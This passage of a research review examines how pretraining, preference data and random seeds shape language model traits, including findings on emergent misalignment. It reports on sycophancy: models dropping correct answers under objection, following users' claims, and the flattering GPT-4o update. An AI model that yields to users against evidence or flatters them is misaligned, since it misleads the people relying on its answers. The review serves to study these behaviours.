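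Post-training made models much firmer. The typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice grew by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the datasets changed by only a few points. Size had little effect on firmness in base models. In a separate check on MMLU, the base Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights was less firm than the post-trained one with 8 billion.

Some sources already swayed every base model more than others. A professor's claim, for example, had more effect than the claim of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons and checked whether each went the same way in a base model and its released descendant. It did in 196 of 200 cases across all lineages and datasets. Post-training mainly changed the size of the differences. In three lineages, it widened the gap between the effects of the weakest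 and strongest suggestions several-fold, while the models trained from Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base.

This supports an origin in pretraining, but "deference" may be too strong a word for part of the effect. Much of the push comes from mentioning a letter, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer but produced at least half the push of the professor's statement. In base models, a statement from a professor or the user added about another 1 to the push, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Giving some weight to a professor is also reasonable when a model is unsure, and web text probably contains many professors who turn out to be right.

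Firmness doesn't fully explain why these results differ from those of Gupta and colleagues. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models, being firmer, generally flipped less than their base models when the claim came before the question. Gupta and colleagues found far more flips after post-training, and some of the models were the same. Chat formatting is unlikely to explain the difference, since Yao and colleagues tested base models with and without it and saw little change. The two teams used different cues and scored different sets of letters, so a good first test would be to run the same prompts through both scoring methods.

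### Objections after the answer

The pattern was different when the challenge came after the model's answer. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives neither a reason nor an alternative. They sorted the MMLU questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. Except for Qwen2.5 on the two least firm fifths, base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in each fifth, and they gave up almost none of their firmest answers. The released assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness.

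Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a less firm one. The released Qwen2.5 did behave that way, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

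The claim that post-training creates this behavior rests on three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. One of the three, the Llama 3.1 base model, is an exception because it switched to a named alternative about half the time, however firm its answer. Base models also changed their answers on a dataset with only two options per question. A base model might keep its answer simply because it copies the letter already in the conversation. Naming an alternative would then give it another letter to copy, which could explain Llama's switches. Testing this would require having the model explain its answer in words.

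*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* is a preprint based on two-turn conversations. It uses only one letter from each answer, so its results may not hold for open-ended questions or for models that reason before they reply. Other researchers have not yet repeated the full comparison.

### Preference data that look neutral

Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of post-training makes models give way. Blank and colleagues could test one part, the preference data, because the Olmo 3 team had published it. In almost half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

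The team ran DPO on Olmo 3's fine-tuned checkpoint using only these pairs, and the resulting model gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that training favored the small model's answers, the rate was 0.6%. They then trained on answers from other pairs of models. The log of the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave way.

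Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. An AI judge found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to find the pairs most closely associated with the change, but removing 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

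This complicates the earlier claim that preference training raises agreement when the ratings favor agreement. The Olmo 3 pairs slightly disfavored agreement, yet the model gave way more after training on them. The claim could still be true, since it allows for other causes, but using it to predict Olmo 3's behavior from the visible content of the pairs would have given the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues' equation doesn't help either, since it treats each prompt separately and almost none of these prompts contain an objection.

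DPO can lower or raise the rate at which a model gives way, so knowing that a model went through DPO isn't enough to predict the direction. Yao and colleagues found that DPO lowered the rate in Tülu 3, and so did Blank and colleagues. But when Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled from its level after supervised fine-tuning. A law about this behavior would therefore need a variable for the difference between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. So far, the evidence for such a law comes from one kind of factual test on trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

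### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI offered this general kind of explanation for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew after complaints about flattery. As Shapira and colleagues summarize it, OpenAI said that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

An invented example shows how changing the weight could have this effect. Suppose the reward is an accuracy score plus *w* times a score for immediate approval. A correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, while a flattering agreement scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for approval. When *w* is 1, the correction's total is 1.2 and the agreement's is 1, so training favors the correction. Raising *w* to 1.5 changes the totals to 1.3 and 1.5, so training favors the agreement, even with the same raters and base model.

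The complaints concerned one version, but the explanation could apply to any model trained with a similar mix of rewards. Outsiders can't check it for GPT-4o because they have neither the reward nor the two sets of model weights. They could test it in an open model by varying how much the reward depends on immediate approval.

### When models acquire their stated values

Other traits develop differently. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them throughout the process with 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

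Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions early. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with the peak in the first tenth of that stage. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The training data had similar leanings, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

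Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two popular datasets barely changed these values, but one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. Most other shifts were much smaller. They attribute the small shifts to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. They also wrote new pairs with opposite positions and marked the supportive answer as preferred. On these pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, left it unchanged.

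When preferred and rejected answers looked alike, then, stated values mostly changed little, but how often Olmo 3 gave way changed a lot. One possible reason is that Olmo 3's pairs came largely from two models with very different habits, whereas popular preference datasets often draw on many models. Researchers could test this by running DPO on answers from two models that disagree about immigration, using only prompts on other subjects. If the trained model's position on immigration moved, that would show that stated values can be influenced in the same hidden way as sycophancy.

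### One name for several behaviors

Researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean adopting a user's opinion, following a claim placed before a question, abandoning an answer after an objection, or flattering the user. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the tendency to follow a claim begins in pretraining, while the tendency to abandon an answer mostly begins in post-training. Neither result explains the praise that GPT-4o's users complained about.

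Internal evidence also suggests that similar behaviors can have different mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues compared the directions inside the models associated with their seven cues. A user's suggestion and a false record of the model's own earlier answer both pull a model toward a particular option, but their directions differed and were partly opposite in Llama 3.1.

An explanation of how training produces sycophancy therefore has to specify the test, including who makes the claim put to the model and whether the model has already answered. Developers who correct a bias in preference ratings may still not remove a sycophantic tendency that the base model already had. Yao and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would keep a firm answer when someone objects without giving a reason, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and yield less readily when its answer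 is firmer. None of their 13 checkpoints did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one.

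## Repeating the same training run

Developers usually release one result of each training stage. Comparing released checkpoints can show that a model gave in to users more often after preference training, but not that the same would happen if the developer ran that stage again. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training with new random seeds and change nothing else. A trait that appears in every run probably comes from the training regime. If it appears in only some runs, it depends partly on chance, and a theory of training can at most predict how likely it is.

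*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) raised this problem for BERT, an older Google model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, mostly using a few released sets of weights, so their conclusions applied to those weights but not necessarily to the training procedure that produced them.

### Suites of repeated runs

Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's processors. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million weights. It added nine runs at each size to the existing one, for a total of 50.

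In both suites, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training text, so researchers can't tell which change made runs differ. Data order therefore counts as chance here rather than as part of the training regime. Initial weights alone can matter, though. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained small models on related tasks with five seeds and identical data, and only some of the runs transferred the ability to handle long inputs from one task to another.

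Some runs fail. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight runs of an ordinary training recipe reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A law about released models can leave out such failures because developers would rarely release them. But researchers should exclude runs for poor quality before they measure the trait they are studying, as this study did. Otherwise they could drop whichever runs contradict their theory.

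### The timing and position of a mechanism

In Trott's comparison of Pythia runs, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at a similar time in each run but in different positions. To measure the timing, he calculated how much of each head's attention went, on average, from a token to the one just before it, then recorded the highest average in the model at each checkpoint.

This maximum rose sharply near step 1,000 in every run. Over all of training, the curves for two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. In larger models, the maximum began to rise slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

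In the smallest model, the heads formed in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, but layers operate in sequence, so the difference in layer is a real difference between runs.

The timing may be less exact than it looks. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 but none in between, so runs a few hundred steps apart could appear simultaneous. Trott also didn't test whether the heads affect the models' predictions.

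### Converging, diverging and converging again

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of five runs at each PolyPythias size. It measures the difference between two runs as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities.

Until about step 16, every run gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs become much more alike as they learn how common each word is. They then become less alike until about step 2,000, as they begin to use context, and after that they slowly become more alike again.

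The runs' predictions diverge even though each run keeps getting better at predicting text. For example, two runs might at first give "tea" the same low probability everywhere. One then learns that "tea" often follows "cup of", while the other learns that it often follows "pot of". Both now predict better, but they give "tea" different probabilities after each phrase.

Runs of larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the", and they ended further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. Trott found a similar pattern in how Pythia models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Runs began to agree after 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, then agreed less for a while, and in larger models later agreed more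 again.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that the slow reconvergence begins just as in-context learning improves, and they suggest that induction heads may stabilize training. The only evidence for this so far is the timing. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but their first checkpoint after the start of training came too late to show the earlier phases.

Runs with similar scores can give different answers. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same size mostly had similar accuracy. They measured agreement between runs on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, possibly because all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers, then settled at about 0.5. If two runs choose each of four options equally often,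 a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. A law could therefore predict a new run's score much better than its answer to a particular question.

### Gender bias in 25 runs

Sellam and colleagues found a similar contrast between accuracy and bias. They built systems on the MultiBERTs to decide whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people in 60 occupations, then correlated each system's gender bias by occupation with American labor statistics. Accuracy was about the same in every run (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

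A test with only 60 occupations is also imprecise. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences in gender bias scores between Pythia runs, which they suspected came from unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. In the BERT study, training the pronoun system added some variation, but much of the variation came from the pretraining seed.

The effect of changing the data was more consistent across runs than the level of bias. Sellam and colleagues trained each BERT model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns, then compared each model with its own retrained version. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the correlation fell in most of the runs. Comparing one original model with the retrained version of a different one could have shown an increase, because correlations in the retrained models ranged from 0.0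 to 0.4.

One experiment tested whether swapping pronouns from the start of pretraining reduced bias more than adding swapped text at the end. Uncertainty was estimated by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the training runs and the test sentences. The difference was significant when only the runs were resampled (*p* = 0.005), but not when the occupations in the test sentences were resampled too (*p* = 0.132). Training more models therefore doesn't make up for having too few test items.

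### Runs that split into groups

Runs sometimes fall into separate groups instead of spreading out around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs did well and another did badly.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one model at each size would probably have seen the jump and concluded that the ability required a model of that size, even though some smaller models already had it. All-or-nothing scoring can create false jumps, but the runs still fell into groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

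In another experiment, they trained 80 models per setting to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both of two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn that can swim does sing", the first rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn that can swim sing?" and the second gives "Can my unicorn that swim does sing?" When 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that encouraged the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences like the unicorn example. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models followed a rule more consistently, but the rule differed between some of them.

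Zhao and colleagues took the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, randomized its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further 80 times, each with a different random seed. They did this because repeating the full pretraining of a modern model would have cost too much. When 10% of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, some runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored about 25% or higher in every run.

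The runs' training losses formed a single smooth distribution, with no sign of the two groups. A law that predicted behavior from loss alone could therefore miss this kind of split, although the results for Meta's OPT models seemed to allow such a law.

Changing the architecture can change how many runs end up in each group. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small models on sequences of parentheses that fitted more than one rule. Models with one layer mostly followed one of two simple rules. One of these was to check whether a sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Of the 66 models that followed this rule perfectly on new sequences, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three.

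Differences between runs can also help researchers test explanations. Naomi Saphra argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that if an internal structure and a behavior are correlated across many runs that differ only in random seed, the two are probably linked. Researchers can't get this evidence from a single finished model.

### Laws that give a distribution

Suppose a developer trains a chat model ten times, changing only the seed. Seven of the models give way to mistaken users 4% of the time, and three give way 74% of the time. The average is 25%, but a law that predicted 25% would be off by more than 20 points for every run. A better law would give a 70% chance of a rate near 4% and a 30% chance of a rate near 74%.

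If the developer then used ratings that favored agreement more strongly, five models might end up in each group. The average would rise to 39%, even though the rates within the groups stayed the same. The ratings would have changed only the chance that a run ends up in the group that often gives way.

Average accuracy can also fall as models get larger, a pattern called inverse scaling, because fewer training runs succeed. Zhao and colleagues found this over some ranges of model size on a counting task, where average accuracy among the successful runs did not fall.

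Testing a law of this kind takes many runs. One model that gives way 74% of the time would neither confirm nor refute the law in the example. Three runs would miss the smaller group about a third of the time, since 0.7³ is 0.34. If three of ten runs landed in the high group, that result would still be compatible with a true chance of landing there of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Repeated post-training

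Post-training takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it on larger models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the models how much of something to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the allocation would be more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

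Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did, but the seed had only a small effect. Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, so they conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

However, they repeated only the fine-tuning. Each base model came from a single pretraining run, and the two models also differed in architecture and data. The experiment shows that the choice of base model matters, but it doesn't show whether the model's biases came from the pretraining regime or from the seed. The BERT results suggest that the pretraining seed can affect at least some biases.

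*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the seed. Every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the model it started from, but the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule instead. They studied models that misbehave on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They looked for runs that fitted the training data equally well but produced less misbehavior, and found no strong examples. This suggests that the misbehavior did not depend on one particular schedule, although a wider search might still find an exception.

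None of these studies repeated preference training and measured how often the models gave in to users. Researchers could do this with Olmo 3's published preference data by running DPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with many seeds.

### Models trained once

Repeating the pretraining of a frontier model is far more expensive. Each run of the larger Olmo 3 base model takes about 47 days, so nine more would take more than a year on the same processors. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers can rarely look at more than one run of a large model. Among the repeated-run suites that van der Wal and colleagues list, the largest models are ten copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights each, and their checkpoints are not public. When a frontier model has an unusual disposition, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the same training would produce that disposition again, and the developer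 may not know either.

One run might be enough if seeds mattered less in larger models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs of larger models agreed more closely, as did Trott, and Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs became more common as models grew. But the first two studies used models with at most 410 million weights, and their results mostly concern word prediction and grammar rather than dispositions.

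Larger models weren't always more stable, either. Two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights had sudden spikes in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy, while none of the 40 smaller runs did. Van der Wal and colleagues could see warning signs in the weights long before accuracy fell, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. Even with six layers, Zhao and colleagues' grammar models still split between two rules. Even if runs of a very large model agree on everything that smaller models can learn, they might differ in abilities that only models of that size can begin to acquire.

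## Comparing models from different developers

Outsiders can't repeat the training of a frontier model, but several companies have each trained their own. Researchers often treat these models as a substitute for repeated runs. If separately trained models from different developers share a trait (a convergent trait), researchers infer that something common to their training caused it.

Taken literally, this inference is usually right, but it does little to narrow down the cause of a shared trait. Most chat models learn to predict the next token of largely the same web text and then go through similar post-training. The trait could come from the prediction objective, the text or the post-training. It could also come from the test, if the questions push every model toward the same answer.

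### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and answers paired at random had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

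In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that most randomly paired answers respond to different requests, so they would differ even if no model repeated another. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. In Jiang and colleagues' data from 43 models, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. Two models' answers can therefore score about 0.7 without expressing the same idea.

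Part of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues found a similarity above 0.8 in 61% of pairs, while Schaeffer and colleagues found it in only 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from comparing answers from the same model. The lowest averages between different models are barely above the level for different ideas, so the evidence that one model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that different developers' models give similar answers.

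The content of the answers is more informative than the similarity scores. In the data from the 43 models, 90% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made this comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a habit of human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to a few requests, but suspected that most of them came from language models. Wenger and Kenett did include people in a 2025 study, and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

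Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they mention shared data and text written by other models as possibilities. Researchers could narrow it down by giving base models the same requests. If base models chose the river just as often, post-training would not be needed to explain the habit.

### Shared mistakes

Two models may both name Paris as the capital of France only because that is the correct answer, so researchers who look for convergence in factual answers study errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two sets of published answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models on about 12,000 questions and the other from 71 models on about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Picking wrong answers at random would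 have produced agreement of 13% and 33%.

Related models agreed more often. In the first set, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and having the same base architecture added about 8. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. But known relationships explain only a small part of the agreement, since pairs with different developers and architectures still agreed about three times as often as chance would predict.

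More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. In the second set, Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Random choice is again a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was tempting. An accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its mistakes are mostly on questions that are misleading or have a wrong answer key. Two accurate models could therefore make the same mistakes even if their training had little in common.

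Agreement also varies greatly from question to question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. On these questions, the share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged from roughly the level expected by chance to 100%. An explanation based only on the models' training would have to account for these differences between questions.

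### Preferences, politics and internal representations

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study of how much models value various outcomes, reported that more capable models had preferences that were more consistent and more alike across models. Critics reply that the preferences are unstable, because rewording a question can change a model's choice.

A model's answers can be consistent only because the options always appear in the same order. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave OpenAI's davinci-003 model a survey about a thousand times. Its answers identified it as conservative in 99.6% of cases, but as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the order of the options. Its answers about morality leaned to the right in both orders. If two companies' models both chose options by position, they would seem to share a political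 view. Before counting a preference as shared, researchers should check that each model keeps it when they reorder and reword the options.

David Rozado reported in 2024 that chat models from different developers tended to lean left on political tests, while base models showed hardly any leaning. This suggests that the leaning comes from post-training. However, base models often answer questionnaires erratically, and random answers average out near the center. Bhatia and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence because they show that fine-tuning can move a model's stated positions toward those in the data. Models from different developers could therefore move toward ChatGPT's positions if they are all trained on conversations with ChatGPT, such as those in WildChat.

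Models may also develop similar internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which, according to Trott, predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent information in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues cite other evidence of similar representations and suggest that this similarity could explain why models make the same mistakes.

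The amount of data is hard to separate from its overlap, though. Two developers who each collect a tenth of the web may have few documents in common, while two who each collect nearly all of it will share most of them. The shared documents could make their models more alike, even if size and ability had no effect of their own. Similar representations don't guarantee similar behavior either. Laubrock's models, for example, represented the difference between human and AI text but didn't use it in their answers.

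### Galton's problem

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in 350 cultures and argued that societies develop in a general sequence. Francis Galton objected that cultures can also resemble each other because they borrowed customs or inherited them from a common ancestor. This became known as Galton's problem. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* explains that counting related cultures as separate cases overstates the amount of evidence and can produce spurious correlations.

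The problem is old but still common. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for connections between nations (*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*).

When a developer fine-tunes another company's base model, the new model starts with that model's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. They came from various companies and nonprofits, but all descended from six base models. Developers can also use the same web text, methods or data contractors, or train on text written by another company's model, which can pass on that model's traits.

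For example, suppose ten companies' chat models all refuse to name a favorite color. If each model independently had an even chance of this habit, all ten would share it about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Now suppose five of them inherited the habit from one base model, three picked it up from the answers of a single older assistant, and two learned it from examples written by the same contractor. The ten models then amount to three independent observations, and all three would show the habit by chance one time in eight (0.5³).

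Most models are only partly related. If *k* models have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent ones as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.26, ten models count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.26), or about three independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent votes. The figure for human annotators was 5.79, which suggests that tempting wrong answers don't fully explain the overlap in the models' errors. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026),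 five models counted as about 1.6 independent evaluations.

Models that developed the same mistakes separately would have the same correlation as models that inherited them, so these figures don't mean that Kohli's seven families descend from two ancestors. The reason for the overlap makes no difference to a majority vote, but it is essential for finding a cause.

Whether shared training data is a problem also depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that web text produces a trait, the shared web text is the proposed cause, and testing the claim requires a comparison with a model trained on something else. If the claim is that preference training produces the trait, the shared web text is a rival explanation, and adding another model trained on the same text won't rule it out.

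Other fields have found partial solutions. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), researchers in anthropology, biology and linguistics first tried to choose samples of unrelated cases. Biologists then adopted methods that keep related cases and account for their family tree. Language model researchers could similarly choose one model from each lineage, or compare each chat model with its own base model, as Yao and colleagues did to study sycophancy. The second approach removes the effect of whatever a chat model inherited from its base, although the chat models may still share post-training data.

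### Family trees

To correct for relatedness, researchers need to know which models are related, but developers often don't disclose this. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) estimate relatedness from models' outputs, using a method from population genetics. They treat the opening of a text as a gene and its possible continuations as variants of that gene. They found that 128 openings, with 32 continuations of each, gave a good balance between precision and computation. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation because models divide words into tokens differently.

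If two models give a continuation the probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, their similarity is

*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²),

where the sums cover every continuation of every opening. The distance between the models is −log *S*. Suppose there is only one opening, "I like my coffee with". One model continues with "milk" 24 times out of 32 and with "suga" 8 times, and the other does the reverse. The similarity is then 0.375/0.625, or 0.6, and the distance is 0.51. A second algorithm turns the distances between all the models into a tree.

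The method recovered the correct branches for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry their developers had disclosed. Yax and colleagues also applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it mostly grouped them by family. Google's PaLM and Gemini models were on the same branch, and Anthropic's Claude models were on a separate one. The closed chat models are harder to compare because their interfaces add hidden text to the prompt.

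Models can be close together in these trees without being related by descent. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models come from different developers and don't share weights, but they are close together. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The distances also helped predict the benchmark scores of model families left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.68, so the distances may partly reflect ability.

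Using a family tree built from model outputs to correct for ancestry is circular. If two unrelated models converged because of their training objective, their outputs would be similar and the tree would group them as relatives. Correcting for the tree would then remove the convergence the researcher wanted to explain. Evidence about ancestry should therefore come from a source other than the behavior under study.

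When developers release their models' weights, researchers can use them to test whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that tests on weights separated related from unrelated pairs, while comparing outputs did not reliably do so. It also found from the weights that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, so it would have been wrong to count the two as separate cases because they came from different companies.

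Methods based on outputs find close relatives better than they reconstruct the whole family tree. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a model's nearest neighbor belonged to its documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, but dividing all the models into 19 groups barely recovered the families. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree of 305 models and reports that its method detected both known and undocumented relationships.

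*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that PhyloLM's trees don't show which model came first. They also place every model at the tip of a branch, even one from which others in the sample descend. A tree gives each model only one parent, which is a problem when models borrow from others. For example, Olmo 3 learned to give in to users more often because of the Qwen models' answers in its preference data, but a tree based on weights would not show this.

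### Traits on which models differ

Differences between developers' models can rule out explanations that fit their similarities. If all the models learned by next-token prediction and one lacks a trait, next-token prediction is not enough to produce it.

Some traits differ between models only in degree. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models give way to objections more often, but the released assistants still varied widely in how often they did so. Training a model as an assistant may explain the shared increase, while Blank and colleagues' experiments with preference data suggest that the details of that training may explain how large the increase is.

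Of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5's followed misleading cues more often than its post-trained version did. Post-training can't explain how a base model behaves, so this difference between base models probably comes from pretraining.

Models can differ in the form of their answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors instead of giving one, and most of these came from five models. Assistants typically offer choices, so this habit probably comes from post-training. Testing the same models' base versions could confirm this, but companies rarely release them.

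In the study of word ratings, models differed little in how positive they rated each word, but much more in how strongly they associated it with a gender. One explanation is that web text is more consistent about how positive a word is than about its gender associations, so each developer's choice of data could affect the gender ratings more.

A large gap between two companies' models could also arise by chance, even if they were trained the same way, since BERT runs that differed only in their seed varied widely in gender bias. Finding the same gap between several models from each company would be better evidence of a difference in training, if each company's models came from separate pretraining runs.

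## Changing the training on purpose

A trait that several companies' models share could come from anything their training has in common. To find the cause, researchers can train models that differ in one ingredient and compare their behavior. If everything else stays the same, any difference comes from that ingredient or from chance. This design comes closer than any of the others to an intervention in Woodward's sense.

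Changing the training on purpose is also the most expensive method, because every comparison takes at least two training runs. Researchers can afford hundreds of runs of a tiny network or many rounds of fine-tuning, but only a few pretraining runs of a model large enough to become an assistant.

### A grammar rule or a shortcut

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small networks on the same question-forming task that Zhao and colleagues used, with examples that fit both the correct rule and a shortcut. They kept these examples the same and changed a second set of sentences, which the networks only had to copy.

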